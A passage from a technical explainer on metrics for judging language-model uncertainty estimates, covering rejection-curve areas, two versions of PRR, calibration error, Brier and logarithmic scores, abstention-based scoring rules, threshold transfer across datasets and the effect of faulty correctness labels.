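With an accuracy of 25.75%, this gives 0.607, the same as Lin and colleagues report for a perfect ranking of individual TriviaQA answers from the 2022 model OPT.

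Their results show how misleading an AUARC can be without these baselines. The next table shows results on TriviaQA for models from 2022 and 2023. Each question is scored by the share of its 20 sampled answers that were correct. All areas are percentages. EigV uses the similarities between the sampled answers to estimate how many different meanings they contain. P(true) asks the model whether its answer is correct.

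| Model and method | Random ranking | AUARC | Perfect ranking | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, EigV | 61.2 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, EigV | 87.4 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 66% |
| OPT 13B, semantic entropy | 25.8 | 51.1 | 54.7 | 88% |
| LLaMA 2, P(true) | 76.2 | 82.5 | 96.5 | 31% |

EigV has a higher AUARC on GPT-3.5 than on LLaMA, mostly because GPT-3.5 answered more questions correctly. EigV did better on LLaMA relative to what was possible. An AUARC of 51.1 is close to the maximum for OPT, even though it looks much worse than 82.5, which is less than a third of the way from random to perfect.

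The perfect baseline also depends on what the uncertainty estimate has to predict. With LLaMA on Natural Questions, EigV had an AUARC of about 40.4, compared with 23.6 for a random ranking. A perfect ranking of the questions by their share of right answers would score 47.7, so EigV got 70% of the possible gain over random. A perfect ranking of individual answers would score 57.7, because it could also separate right from wrong answers to the same question. EigV cannot do that because it gives one score per question, and measured against this higher baseline it got 49% of the possible gain.

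Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. That value is 0.113 for both P and Q, so their excess AURCs are 0.245 and 0.125. Geifman and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove the effect of the model's accuracy, but it removes only part of that effect. A random ranking has an excess AURC of about 0.31 when the base error rate is 40% and about 0.02 at 2%. Normalized AURC, which Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2023, divides the excess by its value for a random ranking, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. P scores 0.85 and Q scores 0.44.

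Normalizing is useful for judging the ranking, but it can make the worse system look better when models differ in accuracy. Models A and B from the previous section got 60 and 90 of 100 questions right and had AUROCs of 0.875 and 0.5. Their normalized AURCs are 0.30 and 1, so A looks much better. Their raw AURCs are 0.19 and 0.10, which correctly show B as better.

### Counting errors over all answers

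Selective risk divides the number of errors among the kept answers by the number of answers kept, so one error changes it a lot when the program keeps few answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing by the total number of answers instead and calls the result generalized risk. If a program keeps eight of ten answers and three of the eight are wrong, the selective risk is 3/8 and the generalized risk is 3/10. The area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, AUGRC, is the average generalized risk over all coverages.

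For right-or-wrong labels, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy and the AUROC. To see this, draw two answers at random and set the threshold at the confidence of the first. AUGRC is the probability that the second answer is wrong and that the program keeps it. This can happen in two ways:

- The first answer is right and the second is wrong, which has probability acc × (1 − acc). The wrong answer then has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.
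- Both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)². By symmetry, the second has the higher confidence half the time.

Adding the two cases gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

For P this is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.14, and for Q it is 0.15, so P is now slightly better. The formula is exact for a finite set of answers if straight lines join the points of the curve, starting from zero coverage. It also holds when there are ties, because the curve is a straight line across each tied group, as the ROC curve is.

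Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that two random answers are either both wrong, or one right and one wrong with the wrong one more confident. But that probability is twice AUGRC, because it does not matter which answer came first. For P, the probability is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. The factor of two also explains why AUGRC cannot exceed 0.5, even for a model that gets everything wrong.

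They argue that any measure covering all thresholds should meet five requirements:

- It responds both to the model's accuracy and to the quality of the ranking.
- It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one, as AUROC does.
- It works with any kind of confidence score.
- It works with any error function, including graded ones.

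In their assessment, AUGRC meets all five requirements. AUROC fails the first because it ignores accuracy, and AURC fails the second and third. Models A and B illustrate the first requirement. Their AUGRCs are 0.11 and 0.05, so B correctly scores better.

AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when comparing methods that score the same answers. Accuracy is then the same for every method, so by the formula a higher AUROC always means a lower AUGRC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on predictions about rare diseases, checked the formula on its own runs and found agreement to within 0.00001. It therefore reported AUROC and did not count AUGRC as independent support for its comparisons. AUGRC is more useful for choosing between whole systems, where changing the model or training method affects both the answers and the confidences.

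### Two measures called PRR

Researchers use "prediction rejection ratio" (PRR) to refer to two different calculations. Both divide a method's gain over random rejection by the gain of a perfect ranking, so a perfect method scores 1 and a method worse than random scores below 0.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, imagine that a person replaces each rejected answer with a correct one, so the curve shows the remaining errors as a share of all answers. Random rejection gives a straight line from the base error rate down to zero. With a perfect ranking, the curve reaches zero when the share rejected equals the base error rate.

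The errors that remain are the wrong answers kept, so the height of this curve is the generalized risk. Write e for the base error rate, 1 − acc. The area is e/2 under the random line, e²/2 under the perfect one, and AUGRC under the method's own curve. Then

PRR = (e/2 − AUGRC) ÷ (e/2 − e²/2).

The denominator equals acc × e/2. Substituting the formula for AUGRC, the numerator becomes acc × e/2 − (1 − AUROC) × acc × e. The factor acc × e cancels, leaving

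all-answers PRR = 1 − 2 × (1 − AUROC) = 2 × AUROC − 1.

P therefore scores 0.50 and Q 0.42. Malinin and Gales say their measure does not depend on classification performance and so allows comparisons between models with different base error rates. The base error rate does cancel, but Ashukha and colleagues' objection to comparing AUROCs between models applies here too. Model A would score 0.75 and model B zero, even though B is more accurate.

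With graded quality, the all-answers PRR is more than a rescaled AUROC. The area is then a sum of quality losses weighted by position, and the argument that linked CPA to Spearman's correlation turns it into a count of pairs. Each pair has a weight equal to the difference between its two qualities, and

all-answers PRR = (weight of pairs in the right order − weight of pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (total weight).

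The result is (2.4 − 0.9)/3.3, or 0.45, for X and (2.2 − 1.1)/3.3, or 0.33, for Y. X now scores higher, although Y had the higher AUARC. This measure penalizes Y more for ranking the worthless answer d too high than it penalizes X for ranking a below b and c.

Malinin and Gales graded the quality of each sentence, using word error rate for speech recognition and word overlap with a reference (BLEU) for translation. The best of their uncertainty estimates reached a PRR of 66% on clean audiobook recordings but only 46% on English–German translation. They attribute part of this gap to the grading, because a good translation can share few words with the reference.

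The other version of PRR averages the quality of the answers kept and ignores the rejected ones. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), on programs that convert sentences into graphs of their meaning, gives an explicit formula. After each rejection it divides the total quality of the remaining answers by their number. This is the accuracy–rejection curve again, so over the full range

kept-answers PRR = (AUARC − random AUARC) ÷ (perfect AUARC − random AUARC) = 1 − normalized AURC.

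P scores 0.15 and Q scores 0.56. The shares of possible gain in the table of Lin and colleagues' results are also kept-answers PRRs, although their paper does not use that name.

The name PRR doesn't show which version a paper used, and the citation may not either. *ReDAct* (2026), on when language-model agents should defer a decision, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) both cite Malinin and Gales for PRR, but both describe the average quality of the answers kept. If a paper reports AUROC and PRR for the same right-or-wrong labels, readers can check the version, because the all-answers PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Liu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.649 and 0.742 for Qwen3-4B, which would give all-answers PRRs of 0.298 and 0.484. The PRRs they report are 0.254 and 0.410, as one would expect from a measure based on the answers kept.

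### How much should one confident error count?

P and Q are equally accurate and P has the higher AUROC, yet Q has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues consider this kind of result a flaw because it breaks their second requirement. They found a real case on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where they compared two image classifiers with different confidence scores. One had both the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but the other had the better AURC. They traced this to a few very confident errors among the 446 made by the more accurate classifier. For both classifiers, the images behind such errors were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the labels.

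The extra weight grows with the size of the test set. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the ranking is perfect. Moving one error from near the bottom to the top lowers the all-answers PRR from 1 to 0.96 and the kept-answers PRR from 1 to 0.85. If that answer was in fact right and the reference was wrong, one bad label caused the entire 0.15 drop in the kept-answers PRR.

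But some users want confident errors to count heavily, because these errors stay among the answers kept even when the program rejects nearly everything else. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC but chose excess AURC as a main measure, to emphasise performance at low coverage. The two measures ranked the methods in that study similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

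At any single coverage, selective and generalized risk rank methods the same way, because they count the same errors and differ only in the denominator. Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. The dispute is therefore about how much each coverage should count in the average. AURC gives the selective risk at 10% coverage the same weight as the selective risk at 90%, while AUGRC gives it a ninth as much.

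The third requirement, that a measure should count swaps, largely settles the question in advance, because it gives an error at the top of the ranking no weight beyond the pairs it puts in the wrong order. A user who plans to publish only the three surest of ten answers has no reason to accept that requirement and would prefer Q, while one who keeps between five and eight answers would have one fewer error with P. AUGRC suits a system that has to answer most questions, and AURC better suits a user who will act on a small, confident selection. Even that user may do better to look at the error rate for the selection itself, since AURC also averages over coverages they will never use.

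### How far should the curve go?

Many researchers cut off the curve before it reaches very low coverages. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* computes PRR only up to 50% rejection because rejecting more than half of the answers is typically impractical. *ReDAct* also stops at 50%, but because excessive rejection can artificially inflate the quality measures. Lin and colleagues note that their accuracy–rejection curves are noisy at high rejection rates, where few answers remain. When only ten of 1,000 answers remain, each one changes the accuracy by ten percentage points.

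Besides removing noise, the cut gives the same weight to every error in the more confident half of the ranking, because each of these errors is present at every coverage from 50% to 100%. In the example with 1,000 answers, moving one error to the top would reduce the kept-answers PRR to 0.97 with the cut, compared with 0.85 without it.

It also reverses the result for P and Q. Averaged over five to ten answers kept, the kept-answers PRR is 0.71 for P and 0.21 for Q, compared with 0.15 and 0.56 over the whole curve. P now scores higher because it has only one error among its five most confident answers, while Q has two. It no longer matters that P's error is its most confident answer. A paper could therefore report either method as the clear winner under the name PRR, depending on where it stopped the curve.

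Other papers use different limits. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% of the curve for one set of recordings and the first 30% for another, to reflect how common hallucinations are in each. This makes sense if the aim is to remove about as many answers as there are hallucinations, but the two PRRs then cover different ranges, which makes them hard to compare.

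Problems also arise when a paper does not state what range its curve covers. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier finding about a yes-or-no flag that marks whether a model's entropy falls steadily as it reasons. The flag accepted 73.7% of the answers in the original study, and some of that study's AURC figures looked as if the curve had stopped there. But the study also reported an AURC of 0.068 for a perfect ranking. At 63% accuracy, a perfect ranking would give about 0.01 if the curve stopped at 73.7%, and about 0.08 if it covered all the answers.

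The reproduction therefore calculated AURC both ways. The original claim that the flag beats all the low-compute alternatives did not hold across the full set of models and tasks with either range. On a set of school mathematics problems, it held with both ranges for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but for Llama 3.1 8B it held only when the researchers stopped the curve at 73.7%.

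## When should the uncertainty be tested as a probability or at one threshold?

Rejection curves, like AUROC, depend on the order of the confidences but not on their values. The values matter to someone who reads a confidence before deciding whether to trust an answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and methods F and G rate the same 50 answers as more reliable. Of these 50 answers, 40 are right, compared with 20 of the other 50. Method F assigns a confidence of 99% to the first group and 90% to the second, while method G assigns 60% and 50%. Both methods have an AUROC of 0.708. But a user who acts only on answers with at least 95% confidence would act on 50 answers with method F, 10 of them wrong, and on none with method G.

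Confidences are worth testing as probabilities when people or programs will treat them as the chance that an answer is correct. If the application only accepts or rejects answers at a threshold chosen in advance, a test at that threshold is enough.

### Expected calibration error

A confidence score is calibrated if 70% of the answers with a confidence of 70% are right, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score departs from this. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

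ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If each group of 50 has its own bin, method F has an ECE of ½ × |0.80 − 0.99| + ½ × |0.40 − 0.90| = 0.345, and method G has an ECE of ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If one wider bin held both of G's groups, its average confidence would be 55% and its accuracy 60%, so the ECE would be only 0.05. G is underconfident about one group and overconfident about the other, and the two errors partly cancel. Narrow bins can make the ECE too high, because with few answers in each bin, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of ten answers, a perfectly calibrated confidence of 70% differs from the bin's accuracy by 0.11 on average.

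The ECE can even depend on which bin includes a confidence that falls on the edge between two. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two right answers at a confidence of 0.9 and two wrong ones at 0.99 and 0.01. With ten equal-width bins, the ECE is 0.30 if 0.9 belongs to the lower bin and 0.20 if it belongs to the upper one. Four answers are an extreme case, but models that state their confidence often choose round numbers, which fall on the edges.

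A more basic weakness of ECE is that it does not measure how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones. A method that always states 60% in the example would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of assigning confidences to the answers of a model that is right half the time. Stating 75% for every right answer and 25% for every wrong one separates them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25. The ECE is lower for stating 50% every time (zero), and even for stating random numbers between 25% and 75% (0.125).

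### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the average of (s − z)², where s is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the average of −ln s for right answers and −ln(1 − s) for wrong ones. Lower is better for both, and neither needs bins.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected score for stating s is

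p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not involve s, and the squared term is zero only when s = p. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected value is −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is also zero only when s = p.

The average absolute error |s − z| looks similar but is not proper. Its expected value, p + s(1 − 2p), is linear in s, so a method does best by stating 100% whenever p is above 50%. For an answer that is right with probability 70%, the expected error is 0.42 if the method states 70% but only 0.30 if it states 100%. Wu and colleagues use this average as an "unbinned" ECE in their example, but it rewards exaggeration and does not measure calibration.

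The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let a be the accuracy over all answers. Then

Brier score = calibration part − separation part + a(1 − a).

The calibration part is the average squared gap between the confidence of an answer's group and that group's accuracy. The separation part is the average squared gap between the group's accuracy and a. The last part is irreducible for a given set of answers, and it is the score of a method that always states a. For method G, the three parts are

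- calibration: ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.025
- separation: ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.04
- irreducible: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

so its Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The next table compares it with three other sets of confidences for the same 100 answers:

| Confidences for the two groups | AUROC | ECE | Calibration part | Separation part | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
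| Method F: 99% and 90% | 0.708 | 0.345 | 0.143 | 0.04 | 0.343 | 1.18 |
| Method G: 60% and 50% | 0.708 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.225 | 0.64 |
| Constant: 60% and 60% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Corrected: 80% and 40% | 0.708 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

ECE ranks the constant above G and no lower than the corrected confidences. The Brier and logarithmic scores rank the corrected confidences first, G second and the constant last. The Brier score also ranks the examples from Subramani and colleagues sensibly, giving 0.06 to the method that separates the answers perfectly, 0.25 to the constant and 0.27 to the random numbers.

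The two scores differ most on confident errors. The Brier score of a single answer is never above 1, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit. An error at 99% confidence gets a logarithmic score of 4.6, one at 99.99% gets 9.2, and one at 100% gets infinity. Language models sometimes state 100% confidence, so researchers who use the logarithmic score have to cap the confidences, and the cap affects the result.

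Comparing Brier scores between models can mislead, because the irreducible part depends on accuracy. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, a constant confidence of 90% has a Brier score of 0.09. That is far better than the 0.20 for the corrected confidences above, even though only the corrected confidences carry information about individual answers.

### Turning other scores into probabilities

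An entropy of 1.7 or a similarity of 0.4 is not a probability, so ECE and the Brier score cannot be applied to it directly. Using them requires first learning a mapping from the score to the probability that the answer is correct, using labelled answers outside the test set.

Isotonic regression is a common choice. It fits the best-fitting curve that never falls as confidence rises. Suppose five equal-sized groups of held-out answers, from least to most confident, are 20%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 90% correct. The second and third groups are out of order, so isotonic regression merges them and assigns 45% to both. The other groups keep their accuracies as their probabilities. A new answer gets the probability of the group where its score falls.

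On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 answers to fit this mapping and another 1,000 to test it. The mapping reduced the ECE of the confidences stated by Llama 3.3 70B (2024) from 68% to 1.5%. Fitting it did not require many labelled answers. For GPT-oss-120B, the ECE was 24% with ten, 14% with 25, and between 6% and 9% with 50 or more.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network as the mapping, with the raw score as its only input. For the entropy of Qwen3-4B's answers on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 53% to 6%, while the AUROC barely changed (0.735 to 0.739). The initial 53% means little because it depends on how one converts entropy to a number between 0 and 1.

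Unlike isotonic regression, a neural network can change the order of the scores. One score based on the internal states of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.175 on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, and 0.822 after mapping. Reversing the score's sign would have given 0.825. The raw score was informative but ranked the answers in the wrong direction, and the labels were enough to correct that.

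The result therefore depends on both the method and the mapping. A poor value can come from an uninformative score, an unsuitable mapping or too few labels. A fair comparison uses the same type of mapping and the same held-out answers for every method.

A score that contains almost no information can also have a low ECE after mapping, because a good mapping gives every answer roughly the average accuracy, which is the constant forecast again. With Ministral 3 8B on science questions, Srey and colleagues report that P(true) had a lower mapped ECE than sequence likelihood (2.9% versus 10.1%) but also a lower AUROC (0.51 versus 0.74). They point out this degenerate case and report AUROC next to ECE for that reason.

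### Should a comparison include calibration?

Traub and colleagues object that the Brier and logarithmic scores assess ranking and calibration together, which makes methods harder to compare when the aim is to reject uncertain answers. In the table above, method F ranks the answers better than the constant does, and rejecting the half that F rates less certain would cut the error rate from 40% to 20%. F still has the worse Brier score because its stated numbers are so far off. Traub and colleagues add that neither score works with arbitrary confidence scores.

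They are right about a program that uses only the order. It can choose a threshold on labelled data, and it doesn't matter whether that threshold is 0.95 or 3.2. But a doctor who sees "99%" next to an answer, or a program that multiplies the confidence by the loss from an error, uses the number itself. F would harm both, and AUROC cannot detect this. Murphy's split also removes much of the blurring, because a paper can report calibration and separation separately.

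Another option is to report a measure of each. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) covers models that return a verdict with a probability. It reports ECE with ten bins, the AUROC of the confidence for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, and the share of errors made at a confidence of 90% or more. It also reports the slope of a fit relating the log-odds of the true label to the log-odds of the model's stated probability. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. With a slope of 0.5 and no other bias, for example, a stated 99% corresponds to a true probability of about 91%. Most of the models were mildly overconfident, less so than the GPT-6 models in the study, but their confidence separated right from wrong verdicts only moderately well.

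### Risk and coverage at one threshold

Some applications fix the operating point in advance. If a support team can handle 30% of the questions itself, the relevant metric is the selective risk at 70% coverage. If at most 5% of published answers may be wrong, the relevant metric is the largest coverage that stays within that limit. Traub and colleagues accept such metrics for a specific application, such as telling a patient how reliable an accepted diagnosis is, but not for judging methods in general.

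Whether method P or Q from the first section is better depends on the limit on selective risk. At a limit of 20%, P can keep seven of the ten answers and Q only three. At 10%, P cannot keep any, because its most confident answer is wrong, while Q still keeps three.

Coverage at a fixed risk is measured over a whole set of answers, which makes it awkward as a training target. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore computes the threshold from a batch of questions at the user's risk tolerance, and rewards the model for confidences that fall on the correct side of it. A second reward encourages finely graded confidences, because a model that states only a few round numbers leaves few thresholds to choose from.

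Testing at a single threshold also makes poor use of the data. For example, if a program keeps 200 answers and the true risk is 5%, the measured risk has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Choosing the threshold on the same answers makes the result look too good, because the chosen threshold is more likely to be one where few errors happened to occur.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, avoid that bias with the target calibration error (TCE). For a target risk α, they choose the most lenient threshold that keeps the error rate at or below α on held-out answers. They then apply that threshold to the test answers and measure the selective risk R(α). TCE is the average of |R(α) − α| over the chosen targets, in their case 5% to 30%. They prefer TCE to ECE because ECE does not test whether a system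 keeps to a stated risk.

They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, methods based on entropy reached a risk of 15% or less only at trivial coverage, and a threshold set for a strict target let through far more errors than intended. Their results for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA show how this can happen. Many of its answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of exactly zero because the model gave the same answer every time. For example, if 40% of the answers have zero entropy and 12% of those are wrong, the smallest group that a threshold can keep has a risk of 12%, so a 5% target cannot be met. The AUROC of semantic entropy in the Qwen3 4B test was 0.844, which does not reveal this problem. Adding a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal states usually helped.

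When the target risk is 10%, TCE penalizes a risk of 6% as much as one of 14%, although most users would welcome the lower risk. It also ignores coverage, so a method that keeps 5% of the answers can score as well as one that keeps 60%. When a threshold rejects every answer, the risk is undefined, so Phillips and colleagues use the base error rate instead. With a base error rate of 30%, a system that always abstains would have a TCE of 0.125, and so would a random uncertainty score, apart from sampling noise. Papers that report TCE should also report this baseline and the coverage.

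### A scoring rule that allows abstention

One can also build the threshold into the scoring. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)L on average. For answering to break even at p = t, the penalty must be L = t/(1 − t). The expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. An answer that is right with probability 80% is therefore worth 0.6 points at the first threshold, 0.2 at the second and −1 at the third.

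*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating this rule in the test question itself, as some school exams do. (It misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.) Ordinary accuracy gives zero points for both abstaining and answering wrongly, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

Other papers use the same rule on different scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so the expected score is p − t. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a penalty of λ for abstaining and 1 for an error, so answering is best when p is above 1 − λ.

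Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models from 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, along with a cautious version of each that answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. Without instructions about scoring, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right and about 28% wrong, while its cautious version got 61% right and about 9% wrong. The original has higher accuracy, but the cautious version scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%.

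When the questions stated the rule, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. Without the cautious procedure, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

A negative score can mean that the model estimates its chance of being right poorly, or that it estimates it well but answers when it should abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) separates the two by asking for a confidence as well as a decision. The stated confidences stayed flat as the penalty rose, which is correct because the penalty does not change the chance of being right. But the models failed to abstain, and their scores fell far below zero on hard questions. If the confidences are reasonably calibrated, a program can fix this by abstaining whenever the confidence is below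 t.

### From one threshold to all of them

If nobody knows the right threshold, one can average the results over all of them. Take the version of the rule that gives 1 − t, −t or 0 points, and let a program answer whenever the stated confidence s is above t. Compared with perfect decisions, the program loses 1 − t points when it withholds a right answer, which happens at thresholds above s. It loses t points when it gives a wrong answer, which happens at thresholds below s. If every t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average losses are

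- for a right answer: ∫ (1 − t) dt from s to 1 = (1 − s)²/2
- for a wrong answer: ∫ t dt from 0 to s = s²/2

This equals half the Brier score. The threshold t is also the relative cost of a missed error, which Hand called c in his criticism of AUROC. The Brier score therefore applies the same distribution of costs to every method, as he asked. However, it assumes that the user acts on the stated confidences without adjusting them.

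Multiplying all the points by a constant makes no difference at a single threshold, but it matters in an average, because it gives some thresholds more weight than others:

| Weight of threshold t | Loss for a right answer | Loss for a wrong answer | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − s)²/2 | s²/2 | half the Brier score |
| 1/(1 − t) | 1 − s | −s − ln(1 − s) | BAS |
| 1/(t(1 − t)) | −ln s | −ln(1 − s) | logarithmic score |

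The middle row is the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) of Wu and colleagues, who average the version with penalties of t/(1 − t) over all thresholds t. They report it as points earned, with s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. They prove that BAS is proper under any positive weighting of the thresholds, so a hospital, for example, could put more weight on the high ones. BAS penalizes confident errors about as severely as the logarithmic score does, but it penalizes right answers with low confidence much less. In the example with 100 answers, method G scores 0.25 and method F scores −0.21, which is worse than the zero for always abstaining.

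Because the score is logarithmic, Wu and colleagues cap confidences at 99.99%. The penalty for an error at that cap is 8.2 points. It would be 5.9 with a cap of 99.9%, so scores for models that often output 100% confidence depend heavily on the cap.

On SimpleQA, mapping Llama 3.3's confidences to probabilities raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.024. A constant confidence of 19.4%, the model's accuracy, would score 0.020. The mapping removed the harm from overconfidence, but the resulting confidences were hardly more useful than always giving the average accuracy.

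Subramani and colleagues also average over thresholds, but at each threshold they divide the points earned by the points perfect decisions would earn. For a model that is right half the time, the area under their curve is one minus the Brier score. On a tool-calling test, a classifier trained on the models' internal activations had a higher area than a simpler baseline (0.88 against 0.78) but did worse on a smoothed version of ECE (0.06 against 0.02).

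### Carrying a threshold to new data

A threshold chosen on one set of questions may not work on another, even if the uncertainty ranks answers equally well on both. In the example with normal distributions and an AUROC of 0.8 from the section on AUROC in practice, a threshold flagged 10% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. If new questions raise every uncertainty by half a standard deviation, the AUROC is still 0.8, but the same threshold now flags 22% of the right answers and 66% of the wrong ones.

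Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured this for 19 methods. They chose thresholds on 500 labelled answers so as to flag a target share of the wrong ones, then checked what share they flagged among 1,000 test answers. The average recall error is the average difference between the two shares, over all targets from 0 to 1. The test answers always came from TriviaQA in the results below, while the thresholds came from TriviaQA, from Natural Questions or from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model was Llama 3 8B:

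| Method | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| P(true) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| INSIDE (internal states) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Most methods did well when both sets came from TriviaQA. If a third of the answers are wrong, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.03, so these methods had little room to improve. When the thresholds came from mathematics problems, the error rose above 0.2 for several methods. Only four of the 19 methods stayed below 0.10 for every source of thresholds with both Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini: semantic entropy, two versions of eccentricity, and MARS, which weights token probabilities by their importance to the answer.

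Stated confidence did badly even when the dataset stayed the same, probably because of ties. If a model gives most of its wrong answers the same round confidence score, the share of those answers flagged jumps from low to high as the threshold passes that score, and no threshold can reach a target in between.

A method can have a low average recall error without being useful. If the scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.7 would transfer almost perfectly, because it would flag about 30% of the wrong answers on any dataset. It would also flag about 30% of the right answers, which average recall error doesn't include.

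Bakman and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on data that resemble the questions in actual use. The same advice applies to fitting a mapping from scores to probabilities, because the mapping can lose its calibration when the questions change. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 50 labelled answers were enough to remove most of the calibration error, so a small set of labelled answers to real questions may be more useful than a large benchmark from another field.

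## How do faulty correctness labels distort the comparison?

All the measures described so far treat the correctness labels as true. If a correctness function marks a right answer as wrong, AUROC penalizes a method for giving that answer low uncertainty, a rejection curve counts it as an error, and a mapping from scores to probabilities is fitted to the wrong label. Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the uncertainty scores make good and bad methods look more alike, while mistakes that are related to the scores can put a worse method ahead of a better one.

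### Random mistakes

Let a be the share of the answers labelled right that are really wrong, and b the share of the answers labelled wrong that are really right. Suppose the mistakes are random, so that mislabelled answers have the same spread of uncertainties as other answers of the same true quality. Now draw one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong:

- Both labels are true with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The answer labelled wrong then has the higher uncertainty with probability A, the true AUROC.
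- Both labels are false with probability ab. The pair is the wrong way round, so the probability is 1 − A.
- Exactly one label is false with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, so the probability is ½.

Adding the three cases gives

observed AUROC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2.

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows that label errors multiply a method's margin over chance by 1 − a − b.

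Suppose a correctness function mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, in a test of 1,000 answers. With 400 wrong answers, it labels 580 answers right, 40 of them falsely, and 420 wrong, 60 of them falsely. With only 20 wrong answers, it labels 116 answers wrong, and 98 of those are really right. The next table shows the effect on two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75:

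| Base error rate | a | b | Observed AUROC, better method | Observed AUROC, worse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.069 | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.697 |
| 2% | 0.002 | 0.845 | 0.546 | 0.538 |

The same rate of mistakes hides a moderate part of the signal in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. Tests of accurate models therefore need both more answers and more accurate labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, A × (1 − 2p) + p, where p is the chance that a label is flipped. It assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it would put the better method at 0.74 in both rows.

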